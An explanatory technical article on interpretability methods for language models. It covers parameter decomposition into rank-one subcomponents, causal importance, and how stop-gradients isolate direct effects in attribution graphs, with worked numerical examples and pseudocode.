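# Gradient stopping and dataset attribution: tracing a language model's behaviour to its parameter components

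## Parameter components and the questions asked about them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters, or weights, encode what it has learned. They are millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusted gradually until the model predicted well. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations these numbers perform. One of its newer methods, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into many small parts, called parameter components, that add up to the original weights. Researchers hope that each component does one recognisable job.

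After splitting a model's parameters into components, researchers can ask which components produced a given prediction, how they affect one another across a large body of text, and which training texts shaped them. Many of the answers rely on gradients, which researchers often block at chosen places to measure only the influence they care about.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, with each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. The attention part of a layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones and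 has four matrices (query, key, value and output). The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part works on each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a larger number of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a contribution from layer 0 can still be present in layer 3's input. One part of the model can therefore affect another directly, across several layers, as well as through the parts in between.

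The forward pass computes output probabilities from input tokens. The backward pass runs in the opposite direction. It starts from one chosen number, such as the score of a particular next token, and uses the chain rule to find the derivative of that number with respect to every weight and intermediate value. These derivatives make up the gradient.

A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in some internal value. If the derivative is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The derivative describes small changes around the values that the current input produces, so in a network with many nonlinear steps it can be a poor guide to what would happen if the value dropped to zero. Training also uses derivatives, but of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a text. Each training step moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers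 the loss.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the obvious parts of a network, its neurons, attention heads and layers, do not always correspond to single, interpretable computations. Much interpretability work has therefore decomposed the activations, the vectors that flow through the model on a given text. In *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, Goodfire, a company where several of the parameter decomposition researchers work, compares this to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code, which corresponds to the model's weights. Parameter decomposition instead decomposes the weights of the target model, the trained network whose behaviour the researchers want to explain.

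A model's weights can be written as one long vector. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components add up to the model's weight vector. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a single component implements a fact such as "the sky is blue", even though the weights that store the fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers. Subtracting that component should not change the model's output on text that doesn't use the fact.

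Thousands of vectors, each as long as the model itself, would take up far too much memory. Current methods work with a smaller unit, the subcomponent, which belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of two vectors, a write vector $U$ and a read vector $V$:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each matrix $U_c V_c^\top$ has rank one, so it can only produce multiples of $U_c$. For an input $x$, the subcomponent computes the dot product $V_c^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ points along $V_c$, and adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output. "Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for these two steps.

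A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the idea, and also the difficulty with it. Here is one matrix with two different splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

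The upper line shows the column split, in which one subcomponent reads the first input number and the other reads the second. The lower line shows the sum-and-difference split, in which one subcomponent reads the sum of the two input numbers and the other reads their difference. Both splits are exact, but how many subcomponents each one uses depends on the input. For the input (1, 0), both splits give the output (3, 1). The column split uses only one subcomponent, since the other reads a zero, while the sum-and-difference split uses both, adding (2, 2) and (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the sum subcomponent alone produces the output (4, 4), while the column split uses both of its subcomponents.

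So we need the inputs the model actually receives, not just the four numbers in the matrix, to determine which split is right. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make the same point about full-sized models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, where a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and the weights alone are not enough to identify the mechanisms the model uses.

A matrix may also have more subcomponents than rows or columns. This matters because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In one toy network that compresses five input features into two dimensions, Goodfire's researchers started with twenty subcomponents. Training kept five, one per feature, and shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing.

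In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) give some evidence that read and write vectors are more than a way of writing the matrix down. Their 12-layer model had learned to complete the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to "np" and one specific to "pd". They then swapped the write vectors within each pair, with some rescaling, and left the read vectors unchanged. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy target.

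### Activation and causal importance

There are two ways to say that a subcomponent is active on a token, and they can disagree.

The subcomponent activation is the number $V_c^\top x$ from above, which measures how strongly the current input to the matrix points along the read vector. It does not depend on anything that happens later in the model. Doubling $V_c$ and halving $U_c$ doubles the activation but leaves the subcomponent the same, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply activations by the length of $U_c$ when comparing them between subcomponents. In their gradient calculations, they use the plain dot product.

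The causal importance of a subcomponent at a given token is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that describes how much the model's final output depends on it. It is based on ablation, which means removing or weakening a part of the model to see what changes. If $g$ is 0, the subcomponent could be wholly or partly ablated at that token without changing the output. If $g$ is 1, the output depends on the subcomponent being fully present.

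In the earlier sum-and-difference split, both subcomponents have an activation of 1 on the input (1, 0). If everything later in the model depends only on the first output number minus the second, the sum subcomponent has a causal importance of 0, because it writes (2, 2), which contributes nothing to that output difference. The difference subcomponent writes (1, −1) and accounts for all of it. The gradient is consistent with this in this simple linear case, since the derivative of the output difference is 0 with respect to the sum subcomponent's activation and 2 with respect to the difference subcomponent's.

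A subcomponent in a real model can also be active where it has no causal importance. One subcomponent in the study by Bushnaq and colleagues seems to respond mainly to verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", and its causal importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is still 2.9, but its causal importance is 0.

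Testing every combination of removals on every text is infeasible, so a second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts the causal importances from the target model's activations. In the 2026 study, this network is an eight-layer transformer and, judging by its published dimensions, several times larger than the target model. Causal importances can be wrong because they are predictions of what an ablation would do.

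### What makes a good decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It is designed to find components with four properties, and it trains the subcomponents for all four at once.

The components must sum to the model's weights. Learned subcomponents never match a matrix perfectly, so VPD puts the remainder into one extra piece per matrix, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, which makes the sum exact by definition. A penalty keeps the remainder small. The method also fixes the remainder's causal importance at zero, so the reconstruction gets worse if the remainder contains computation the model needs.

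Any one input should need only a few components. VPD penalises the sum of all causal importances, which favours splits that explain each token with few components, as the column split did for (1, 0).

It should be safe to ablate the unneeded subcomponents in any combination, which is a much stronger demand than being able to remove them all together. Suppose someone adds two further subcomponents to the two-by-two example, one writing (5, 0) and one writing (−5, 0), both reading the first input number. They cancel, so the sum is still exact and removing both does no harm, but removing only one badly distorts the output. A test that only ever removes all the unneeded subcomponents together would pass this pair as unimportant. It would also pass a fake decomposition, described by Bushnaq and colleagues, that has a separate component for every text in the dataset, each built to give the right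 output on its own text. This decomposition would reproduce every output and reveal nothing about how the model works. Its components interfere with each other as soon as some of the "unneeded" ones stay switched on.

VPD therefore multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

and trains the masked model to give the same output as the original. With $g = 1$ the mask is always 1. With $g = 0$ it can be anything from complete removal to no change. Some of the values of $r$ come from a random number generator. Others come from an optimiser that searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage, which is adversarial ablation and the source of the method's name.

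The last property is simplicity, without which the whole model could count as a single component. Restricting subcomponents to rank-one matrices achieves much of this, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated jobs, such as one for strongly positive activations and another for strongly negative ones. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use, so a subcomponent the model needs half the time gets a larger penalty than the combined penalty for two that it needs a quarter of the time each. They do not claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they say that a principled one is still missing.

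In their view, components with all four properties would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, assuming that networks beyond toy size have true mechanisms.

VPD is the third in a series of parameter decomposition methods. Braun and colleagues published the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in January 2025. It split the model into full-length components, used gradients to estimate which ones mattered for an input, and trained the top few to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, though Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reported that this took a lot of tuning and left some mechanisms mixed together. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, introduced rank-one subcomponents. It also replaced selection by gradients, which often misjudge causal importance,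 with learned importances and random ablations. VPD added the adversarial ablations and the frequency penalty in May 2026, and was the first of the three to decompose a complete language model.

### The decomposed model

That model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The table that turns tokens into vectors, which the researchers left alone, holds more than half of the parameters. Almost all of the remaining 28 million or so are in 24 weight matrices, six per layer.

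The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, about 205 of the live subcomponents (2.1 percent) have a causal importance above zero, and these approximately reproduce the model's predictions. Layer 1 (counting from 0) has 848 live subcomponents and uses about 19 per token, while layer 3 has 3,472 and uses 92.

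Many subcomponents have a role that a person can name. One in a layer 1 key matrix activates on the word "it", and one in the same layer's value matrix activates on "and", "or" and "but". Others are harder to describe. For example, one in layer 0 responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of scientific contexts.

One encouraging result suggests that these parts reflect the model and not just the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available from half the original number to four times as many, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "alive"). Transcoders, a rival family of methods that decomposes activations, produced more pieces whenever more were available.

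Other findings call for caution. Vigouroux and Sharkey quote a comparison of full decompositions of this same model from different random starting points. Matching each subcomponent with its nearest counterpart gave an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write vectors and 0.51 for read vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. For now, a claim about "the" subcomponent for some behaviour therefore applies only to one particular decomposition. VPD may also work less well on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to a single matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and asked an AI judge to spot the odd one out among examples for each component. The judge was right 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62 percent for their own method. That gap is wide, even considering that they were testing a competitor.

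### Three questions about the parts

Once a model is in pieces, "what caused this behaviour?" can mean at least three things.

1. Which components matter for this output? This concerns a single prediction on a single text, such as "her" after "The princess lost". The answer is a set of components, often drawn as a graph that shows how they feed into one another.
2. How do components interact across a dataset? Here the answer is a number for each pair of components, which summarises how strongly one drives the other over many texts.
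3. Which training examples made a component what it is? This looks back to the time when the weights were still changing. The answer is a list of training texts, with an estimate of how the component would differ without them.

The phrase "dataset attribution" can refer to either of the last two questions, which have little else in common. Bushnaq and colleagues use it to mean the summary of interactions, for which the texts are only a sample on which to run the finished model. The search for formative training examples is usually called training data attribution. They address that only in a suggestion for future work: because subcomponents are directions in weight space, one could express the gradient of any training step in terms of them and see which known parts the step strengthens or weakens.

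An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Given "The fee is £20, payable in", a model predicts "pounds". Ablations on this sentence show that two components matter. One reads the pound sign and writes a signal for British money, and the other reads that signal and raises the score of "pounds".

Over a large dataset, the pound-sign component most strongly influences a component that predicts digits, because nearly every pound sign comes before a number and hardly any comes before the word "pounds". The link that determined the prediction of "pounds" in the fee sentence is real, but it is weak in the dataset-wide summary, and the summary's strongest link did not contribute to that prediction.

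The texts that shaped a component during training may not activate it in the finished model. Early in training, the pound-sign component also responded to dollar signs, so it raised the score of "pounds" in American price lists. Each of those errors produced a gradient that turned the read vector further away from the dollar sign. In the finished model the component is inactive on American price lists, so a search through the texts that activate it would not find them. Without those lists in the training data, it would have become a detector for currency signs in general.

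Each answer needs its own experiment. To check the first, one ablates the two components on the fee sentence and sees whether "pounds" is still the most likely next token. To check the second, one removes the pound-sign component over many texts and observes the digit component. Checking the third requires training the model again without the price lists, because no experiment on the finished model is enough.

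## Measuring one component's direct effect on another by stopping gradients

An attribution graph shows how components combined to produce one prediction. Its nodes are components, and each edge is an arrow labelled with an estimate of how much one component contributed to another. The usual estimate is the gradient attribution, which is the derivative of the target component's activation with respect to the source component's activation, multiplied by the source's activation. If the derivative is 0.5 and the source's activation is 2, the source contributed about 1.

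An ordinary backward pass gives a derivative that includes every route from the source to the target, even routes through other components. An edge should show only the direct effect, which passes through no other component. Researchers isolate this effect with stop-gradients, which leave a value unchanged in the forward pass but treat it as a constant in the backward pass, so the derivative ignores any influence that passes through that value.

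### Why the ordinary derivative is not enough

Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and reaches a target by two routes. It feeds the target directly with a weight of 0.5. It also feeds a middle component with a weight of 3, and the middle component feeds the target with a weight of −0.25. Everything is linear, and there are no other inputs. Writing $s$, $m$ and $t$ for the three activations:

$$m = 3s = 6, \qquad t = 0.5\,s - 0.25\,m = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$$

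The chain rule multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes:

$$\frac{dt}{ds} = 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.25) = -0.25$$

Multiplying by the source's activation gives an attribution of −0.5, which is the source's total effect on the target. A stop-gradient on the middle component treats $m$ as the constant 6, which removes the second route and leaves a derivative of 0.5. The direct attribution is therefore +1.0. Both attributions are correct, and their signs differ because the source raises the target by 1 directly but also drives the middle component, which lowers the target by 1.5.

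The edge from the middle component to the target is −0.25 × 6 = −1.5. The two direct edges into the target add up to −0.5, which is the target's activation. This sum also equals the source's total effect, but only because the middle component has no other input. If another component added 4 to the middle component's activation, the middle component's edge to the target would change to −2.5 and the target's activation to −1.5, but the source's total effect would still be −0.5.

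In a linear system, direct edges split a target's activation into separate contributions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) designed the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* around this property. Their nodes are mostly features, which are units that a transcoder learns from a model's activations, and the edges into a feature sum to its activation before a threshold is applied. Total effects do not add up in this way. In the example, the source's total effect is −0.5 and the middle component's is −1.5. These sum to −2.0, but the target's activation is only −0.5, because both totals include the route through the middle component.

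In a simple stack of layers, one could avoid the problem by looking only at neighbouring layers, which have nothing between them. This doesn't work in a transformer, because the residual stream lets a direct effect skip many layers, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out.

For a subcomponent that writes to the stream in layer 0 and a value subcomponent that reads from it in layer 3, the direct weight is the dot product $V_c^\top U_{c'}$ of the target's read vector and the source's write vector. This leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it. Where neurons or attention lie between the source and the target, the weight also depends on the current input. A backward pass with stop-gradients computes the weight in both cases.

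### The attribution formula

To compute one edge between two subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every subcomponent's activation and causal importance.
2. Choose a source subcomponent and a target subcomponent.
3. Stop the gradients through every subcomponent except the source.
4. Differentiate the target's activation with respect to the source's activation.
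5. Multiply the result by the source's activation and by its causal importance.

For a source $c'$ and a target $c$, this gives

$$\operatorname{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent activation, $g$ is a causal importance, and the star marks the stopped gradients. Each subcomponent has a separate activation at every token, so a full statement also needs the source's position $t_1$ and the target's position $t_2$:

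$$\alpha(c' \to c;\, t_1, t_2) = \left(\frac{\partial a_{t_2,\,c}}{\partial a_{t_1,\,c'}}\right)^{*} a_{t_1,\,c'}\; g_{t_1,\,c'}$$

The appendix of the same study omits the star from the version with positions and describes it as a formula for adjacent layers of the computation. The star makes no difference if two subcomponents are adjacent, because no other subcomponent lies between them, but it is essential for edges that skip layers.

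The causal importance removes sources that the model's output does not depend on. For example, the verb subcomponent from the first section is active on the second "like" of its sentence but has no causal importance there, so all its edges from that position are 0.

With this factor, the edges into a target no longer add up exactly to its activation, because the sum leaves out part or all of the contribution from any source with an importance below 1. Also, causal importance is about the model's final output, so a source can strongly affect a target and still get an edge of 0 if the output doesn't depend on that effect.

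The scale of an edge depends on its target. Doubling a subcomponent's read vector and halving its write vector doesn't change the model. The subcomponent's outgoing edges also stay the same, because the doubled activation cancels the halved derivative, but its incoming edges double. Researchers can therefore compare edges into the same target directly, but they need to rescale edges into different targets before comparing them.

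Whether a positive edge strengthens or weakens a subcomponent's response depends on the sign of that subcomponent's activation. This sign is arbitrary, because reversing both of the subcomponent's vectors reverses it but leaves the matrix unchanged. For example, one subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues studied responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", with a negative activation. A positive edge into it moves the activation towards zero and so weakens the response.

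The estimates are also more exact for some edges than for others. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix read from the residual stream, and apart from normalisation their connections to earlier subcomponents are linear. For these edges, derivative times activation is the source's actual contribution, as long as the normalisation stays fixed. Subcomponents of the second MLP matrix come after the neurons, and those of the attention output matrix come after the attention heads, so for edges into them derivative times activation is only a first-order estimate.

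GELU, a common nonlinear function, has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08 at an input of 1. If one source supplies the whole input to a GELU neuron, the source's gradient attribution to the neuron's output is 1.08, but removing the source would lower that output by only 0.84. The error can be much larger where a function flattens out.

### Code and cost

Taken literally, the five steps require a separate calculation for every pair of subcomponents. With the stop-gradients in the right place, one backward pass gives all the edges into a target. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, provides a stop-gradient under the name "detach":

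```
for W in weight_matrices:           # forward pass, in the model's order
    pre[W] = V[W] · x               # x is the current input to W
    act[W] = detach(pre[W])         # same numbers, no link to x
    track_gradient(act[W])
    y = U[W] · act[W] + detach(remainder[W] · x)
    # pass y on through neurons, attention and residual stream as usual

backward(pre[target])               # one subcomponent at one position
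for source in earlier_subcomponents:
    edge = gradient(act[source]) * act[source] * g[source]
```

The arrays "pre" and "act" hold the same numbers, so the model's output does not change. In the backward pass, the gradient flows from the target back to the entries of "act" and stops there, because "detach" has cut the link to earlier layers. The gradient at each entry is therefore the target's direct derivative with respect to that subcomponent, excluding paths through other subcomponents. For the next target, one clears the gradients and runs the backward pass again.

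Researchers also stop gradients to compute feature graphs. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), computes the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues with one backward pass per target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses an equivalent method, which multiplies the vector that a feature writes by the gradient at the place where the feature writes it.

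The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of targets. The small model from the first section uses about 205 subcomponents per token, so a ten-token prompt has roughly 2,000 nodes, and a complete graph needs about one backward pass for each. To reduce this, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and repeatedly compute the edges into whichever features have the most influence on it so far. Bushnaq and colleagues first narrow the graph down to the subcomponents that one prediction needs, which left 158 nodes for one short prompt.

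The usual reason to prefer gradients to ablations is speed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that interventions need one forward pass per component, while gradients cover all components in parallel but can be unreliable. The saving is very large for total effects on a single output, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates for all of a model's activations with two forward passes and one backward pass.

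Gradients save little computation over ablation when researchers want a complete graph of direct edges. Ablating a source while holding every other subcomponent at its recorded activation shows the source's direct effect on every target in a single forward pass. The full graph therefore takes one forward pass per source with ablation or one backward pass per target with gradients, and there are about as many sources as targets. Ablation also measures the actual change, whereas the gradient gives a first-order estimate. Gradients still take less computation when researchers want the edges into only a few targets.

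Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes most attention connections between tokens exactly zero. These connections have zero attribution, so the calculation can skip them, which cut the time to compute one graph from several hours to several minutes. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the attribution along an edge. However, the graph then describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

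### Edges between token positions

Only attention moves information between token positions, so most edges connect two subcomponents at the same position. The exceptions are edges from key and value subcomponents to the output subcomponents of the same attention layer. These can run from position $t_1$ to any position $t_2$ with $t_1 \le t_2$, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In a ten-token prompt, a key or value subcomponent has 55 possible edges to an output subcomponent in its layer, while other pairs of subcomponents have 10.

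A value subcomponent contributes content that later positions can receive through attention. A key subcomponent affects how strongly later positions attend to its own position, but it has edges only if the gradient can pass through the attention pattern, which some methods hold constant. A query subcomponent affects what its own position attends to, so its edges stay at that position.

The gradients stop at every key and value subcomponent, so an edge that skips layers cannot also change position. In the prompt "< u , v >", the model needs information about the opening bracket to predict the closing one after "v". In the graph, a chain of edges carries this information from a value subcomponent at "<" to an attention output subcomponent at "v", and from there to later subcomponents at "v".

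A single edge can span much more of the model in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. Their features replace the MLPs, but attention heads are not nodes, so an edge can run from a feature at one position to a feature several positions and several layers later. Its weight is a sum over all linear paths through attention heads and the residual stream. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses edges of this kind and labels both ends with a layer and a token position. An influence that travels through attention counts as one direct effect in these graphs, but as a chain of several in a graph of parameter subcomponents.

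### How the choice of nodes changes the edges

A direct effect is one that does not pass through any other component, so it depends on what counts as a component. The table shows the earlier three-component example with four choices of nodes and the same weights and activations in every row.

| Nodes besides the target | Direct edges into the target | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Source and middle | Source +1.0, middle −1.5 | −0.5 |
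| Source only | Source −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Source and middle merged into one node | Merged node −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Source, middle and a relay on the direct route | Source 0, relay +1.0, middle −1.5 | −0.5 |

If the middle component is not a node, the gradient passes through it, and the source's direct effect equals its total effect. If someone finds a relay, a further component that passes the source's signal on to the target, and adds it as a node, the source's direct effect drops to zero. The direct effect is therefore +1.0, −0.5 or 0, depending on the list of nodes. The total effect is −0.5 in all three cases, because it depends only on how the source and the target are defined.

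Ameisen and colleagues use features that can write to many later layers, and each outgoing edge combines the effects of everything a feature writes. They chose these features partly because the resulting graphs are much simpler. Part of that simplicity comes from the choice of nodes, so a simple graph does not show that the model's own computation is equally simple.

Merging subcomponents into larger parameter components also changes graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues have a clustering method for this, but they rarely use it because most subcomponents are interpretable on their own. One of their clusters responds to left angle brackets and contains one value subcomponent in layer 1 and two in layer 2. Merging across layers like this can create loops. If a layer 1 output subcomponent receives input from the cluster's layer 1 part and feeds its layer 2 part, the merged graph has edges in both directions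 between the cluster and the output subcomponent, even though information in the model only flows forward.

There is no agreed rule for what to merge. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, kept the decomposition method fixed and varied only the similarity measure used for clustering. Grouping subcomponents that are active together matched a small network's known mechanisms better than grouping them by similar effects on the output, measured with gradients, which was the opposite of the prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group a language model's features by the gradients that connect each feature to the inputs and outputs. These rules can merge different parts into a node, and edges between parts in the same node disappear from the graph.

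The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that graphs of learned features are hypotheses about a model's computation, not direct readings of it. The same caution applies to parameter components. Different random starting points produced clearly different subcomponents for the same small model, so graphs built from them would also have different edges. An edge is informative to the extent that its nodes correspond to real parts of the model's computation, and the edge itself is no evidence that they do.

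### Choosing between direct and total effects

Direct effects are better for studying mechanism (what a component receives, from where, and what it passes on), and total effects are better for predicting the result of a change. In the three-component example, removing the source would raise the target from −0.5 to 0, because the middle component would lose its input as well. An engineer who relied on the source's direct effect of +1.0 would wrongly expect the target to fall.

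Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define a node's effect on the output through such a change. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first prompt, $x$, but set one node $a$ to the value it has on the second:

$$\text{effect}(a) = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{second}})\big) - m(x)$$

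Everything after the node responds to the new value, so the measured effect includes all routes from the node to the output. Confusingly, Marks and colleagues call this the indirect effect, a term from causal inference for the part of an input's effect that passes through a given node. When a feature is set to zero, Hanna and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the feature's total effect.

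Many graphs combine total and direct effects. In the feature circuits that Hanna and colleagues describe, each node is weighted by its total effect on the output, and each edge by the direct effect of one node on another. Researchers use the total effects to help decide which nodes to keep, and the direct effects to see how those nodes are connected.

One can also calculate total derivatives from direct ones. Put the direct derivatives into a matrix $B$, with the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ giving the direct derivative of node $j$ with respect to node $i$. Then $B^2$ covers all routes with exactly one node in between, $B^3$ those with two, and so on, and the total derivatives are

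$$T = B + B^2 + B^3 + \dots$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. In the example, $B$ contributes 0.5 for the source and the target, $B^2$ contributes 3 × (−0.25) = −0.75, and the total is −0.25, as before. In a nonlinear network, the series gives the correct total derivative as long as the nodes and edges cover every route, but that derivative may still poorly predict the effect of an actual ablation.

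*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) proposes a method between the two. It scores each node as the gradient moves backwards from the output, and stops the gradient at nodes that look irrelevant to the task. Earlier nodes therefore get credit only for paths through nodes that remain in the circuit.

A prediction from the small model shows why it helps to measure both. On the prompt "< u , v >", Bushnaq and colleagues found a layer 2 subcomponent with a strong direct edge to the output ">". It also has strong edges to two layer 3 subcomponents, which feed a third subcomponent in that layer. This third subcomponent has a strong edge to ">" too. From the graph alone, one might expect much of the layer 2 subcomponent's effect to pass through it.

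Ablating a subcomponent measures its total effect. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. This falls to 0.243 without the layer 2 subcomponent, to 0.158 without the last layer 3 subcomponent, and to 0.046 without both. If much of the layer 2 subcomponent's effect passed through the layer 3 one, the two ablations would overlap, and removing both would do less damage than the two separate ablations added together.

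In log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the drops are about 1.3 and 1.9 in the separate ablations and 3.2 in the joint one. The joint drop equals the sum of the separate drops, so there is no sign of an overlap. The nonlinear parts of layer 3 could be masking one, but judging by these numbers, the two subcomponents contribute mostly independently, despite the strong edges between them.

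## Choosing what else to hold constant in the backward pass

A signal travelling from one component to another can pass through attention patterns, normalisation and the activation functions of neurons, which are nonlinear operations but not components themselves. Researchers can let the gradient pass through each of these operations or stop it there. The choice changes the size of an edge and sometimes determines whether the edge exists.

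An attention pattern is the set of weights with which an attention head mixes information from different positions. The head first computes a score for each position it could attend to, as the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, the denominator. In code, holding any of these operations constant takes one more "detach":

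```
weights = detach(softmax(scores))    # attention pattern becomes a constant
x_norm  = x / detach(rms(x))         # so does the normalisation denominator
mlp_out = detach(mlp(x_norm))        # no gradient passes through the neurons
```

Some methods, such as AttnLRP, RelP and GIM, keep a gradient at these operations but calculate it by a modified rule.

### Normalisation denominators

Many models normalise the stream by dividing it by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared values. Everything in the stream contributes to the RMS, so each component slightly affects the input later layers receive from every other component.

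Suppose the stream is (1, 7), where one source wrote the 1 and another wrote the 7. The denominator is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$. A target that reads the second number has an activation of 7/5 = 1.4. With the denominator held constant, the source of the 7 gets an attribution of 1.4 and the other source gets 0. If the gradient also passes through the denominator, the source of the 7 gets 0.028 and the other gets −0.028.

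The general formula explains the difference. For a source that wrote the vector $u$ into a stream $x$, and a target with read vector $v$ and activation $y$, the attribution is

$$\frac{v^\top u}{r} \;-\; y\,\frac{x^\top u}{x^\top x},$$

where $r$ is the denominator. The left-hand term is the attribution with the denominator constant. The right-hand term subtracts the target's activation multiplied by the source's share of the stream, which is 0.98 for the source of the 7. The shares of all sources add up to 1, so the attributions always add up to 0.

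The figure of 0.028 correctly reflects how the target responds to small changes. Raising the 7 by one percent hardly affects the target, because the denominator grows almost as fast. But 0.028 is a poor measure of how much the 7 contributed to the 1.4, since removing the 7 would reduce the target's activation to 0. In a real model, hundreds of components write to the stream and most have a small share of it, so the correction is usually much smaller.

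Holding the denominator constant also has a drawback, because the graph then has no edge for suppression that acts through the denominator. The residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, and Ameisen and colleagues observed the same growth in their 18-layer research model. One conjecture is that models discard old information this way. On this account, a layer writes something new at a larger scale, which raises the denominator, so later layers receive less of what was there before.

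### Transcoders and exactly linear edges

In circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at all three kinds of operation. Stopping it at the MLP outputs would normally remove the MLPs from the graph, so they replace the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that reproduces an MLP's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features replace the MLP's neurons and become nodes in the graph.

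Only linear steps remain between two features. At each layer, a signal either stays in the stream at its own position or moves to another position through an attention head. Staying corresponds to the identity matrix. Moving corresponds to the head's combined value and output matrix, $W_{OV}$, multiplied by the head's attention weight $\alpha$, which is now just a number. Leaving out the constant normalisation factors, the edge from a source with activation $a_s$ and write vector $u_s$ to a target with read vector $v_t$ is

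$$a_s\; v_t^\top \Big(\sum_{\text{paths}} \pi_{\text{path}}\Big) u_s,$$

where each $\pi_{\text{path}}$ is a product of such steps. Because nothing in the sum depends on the source's activation, the edge is the source's exact contribution on that prompt. The attention weights and denominators differ on another prompt, and so do the edges.

The exactness applies to a modified model. When transcoders replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoders' errors back in as constants, which makes the output match the original model's exactly. These errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a chain of edges cannot be traced back past them.

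Even if a modified model's outputs match the original's, its mechanisms may differ. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The effects differed much more in size than in direction, which the researchers suspect is due to the constant denominators.

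### One attention head with two keys

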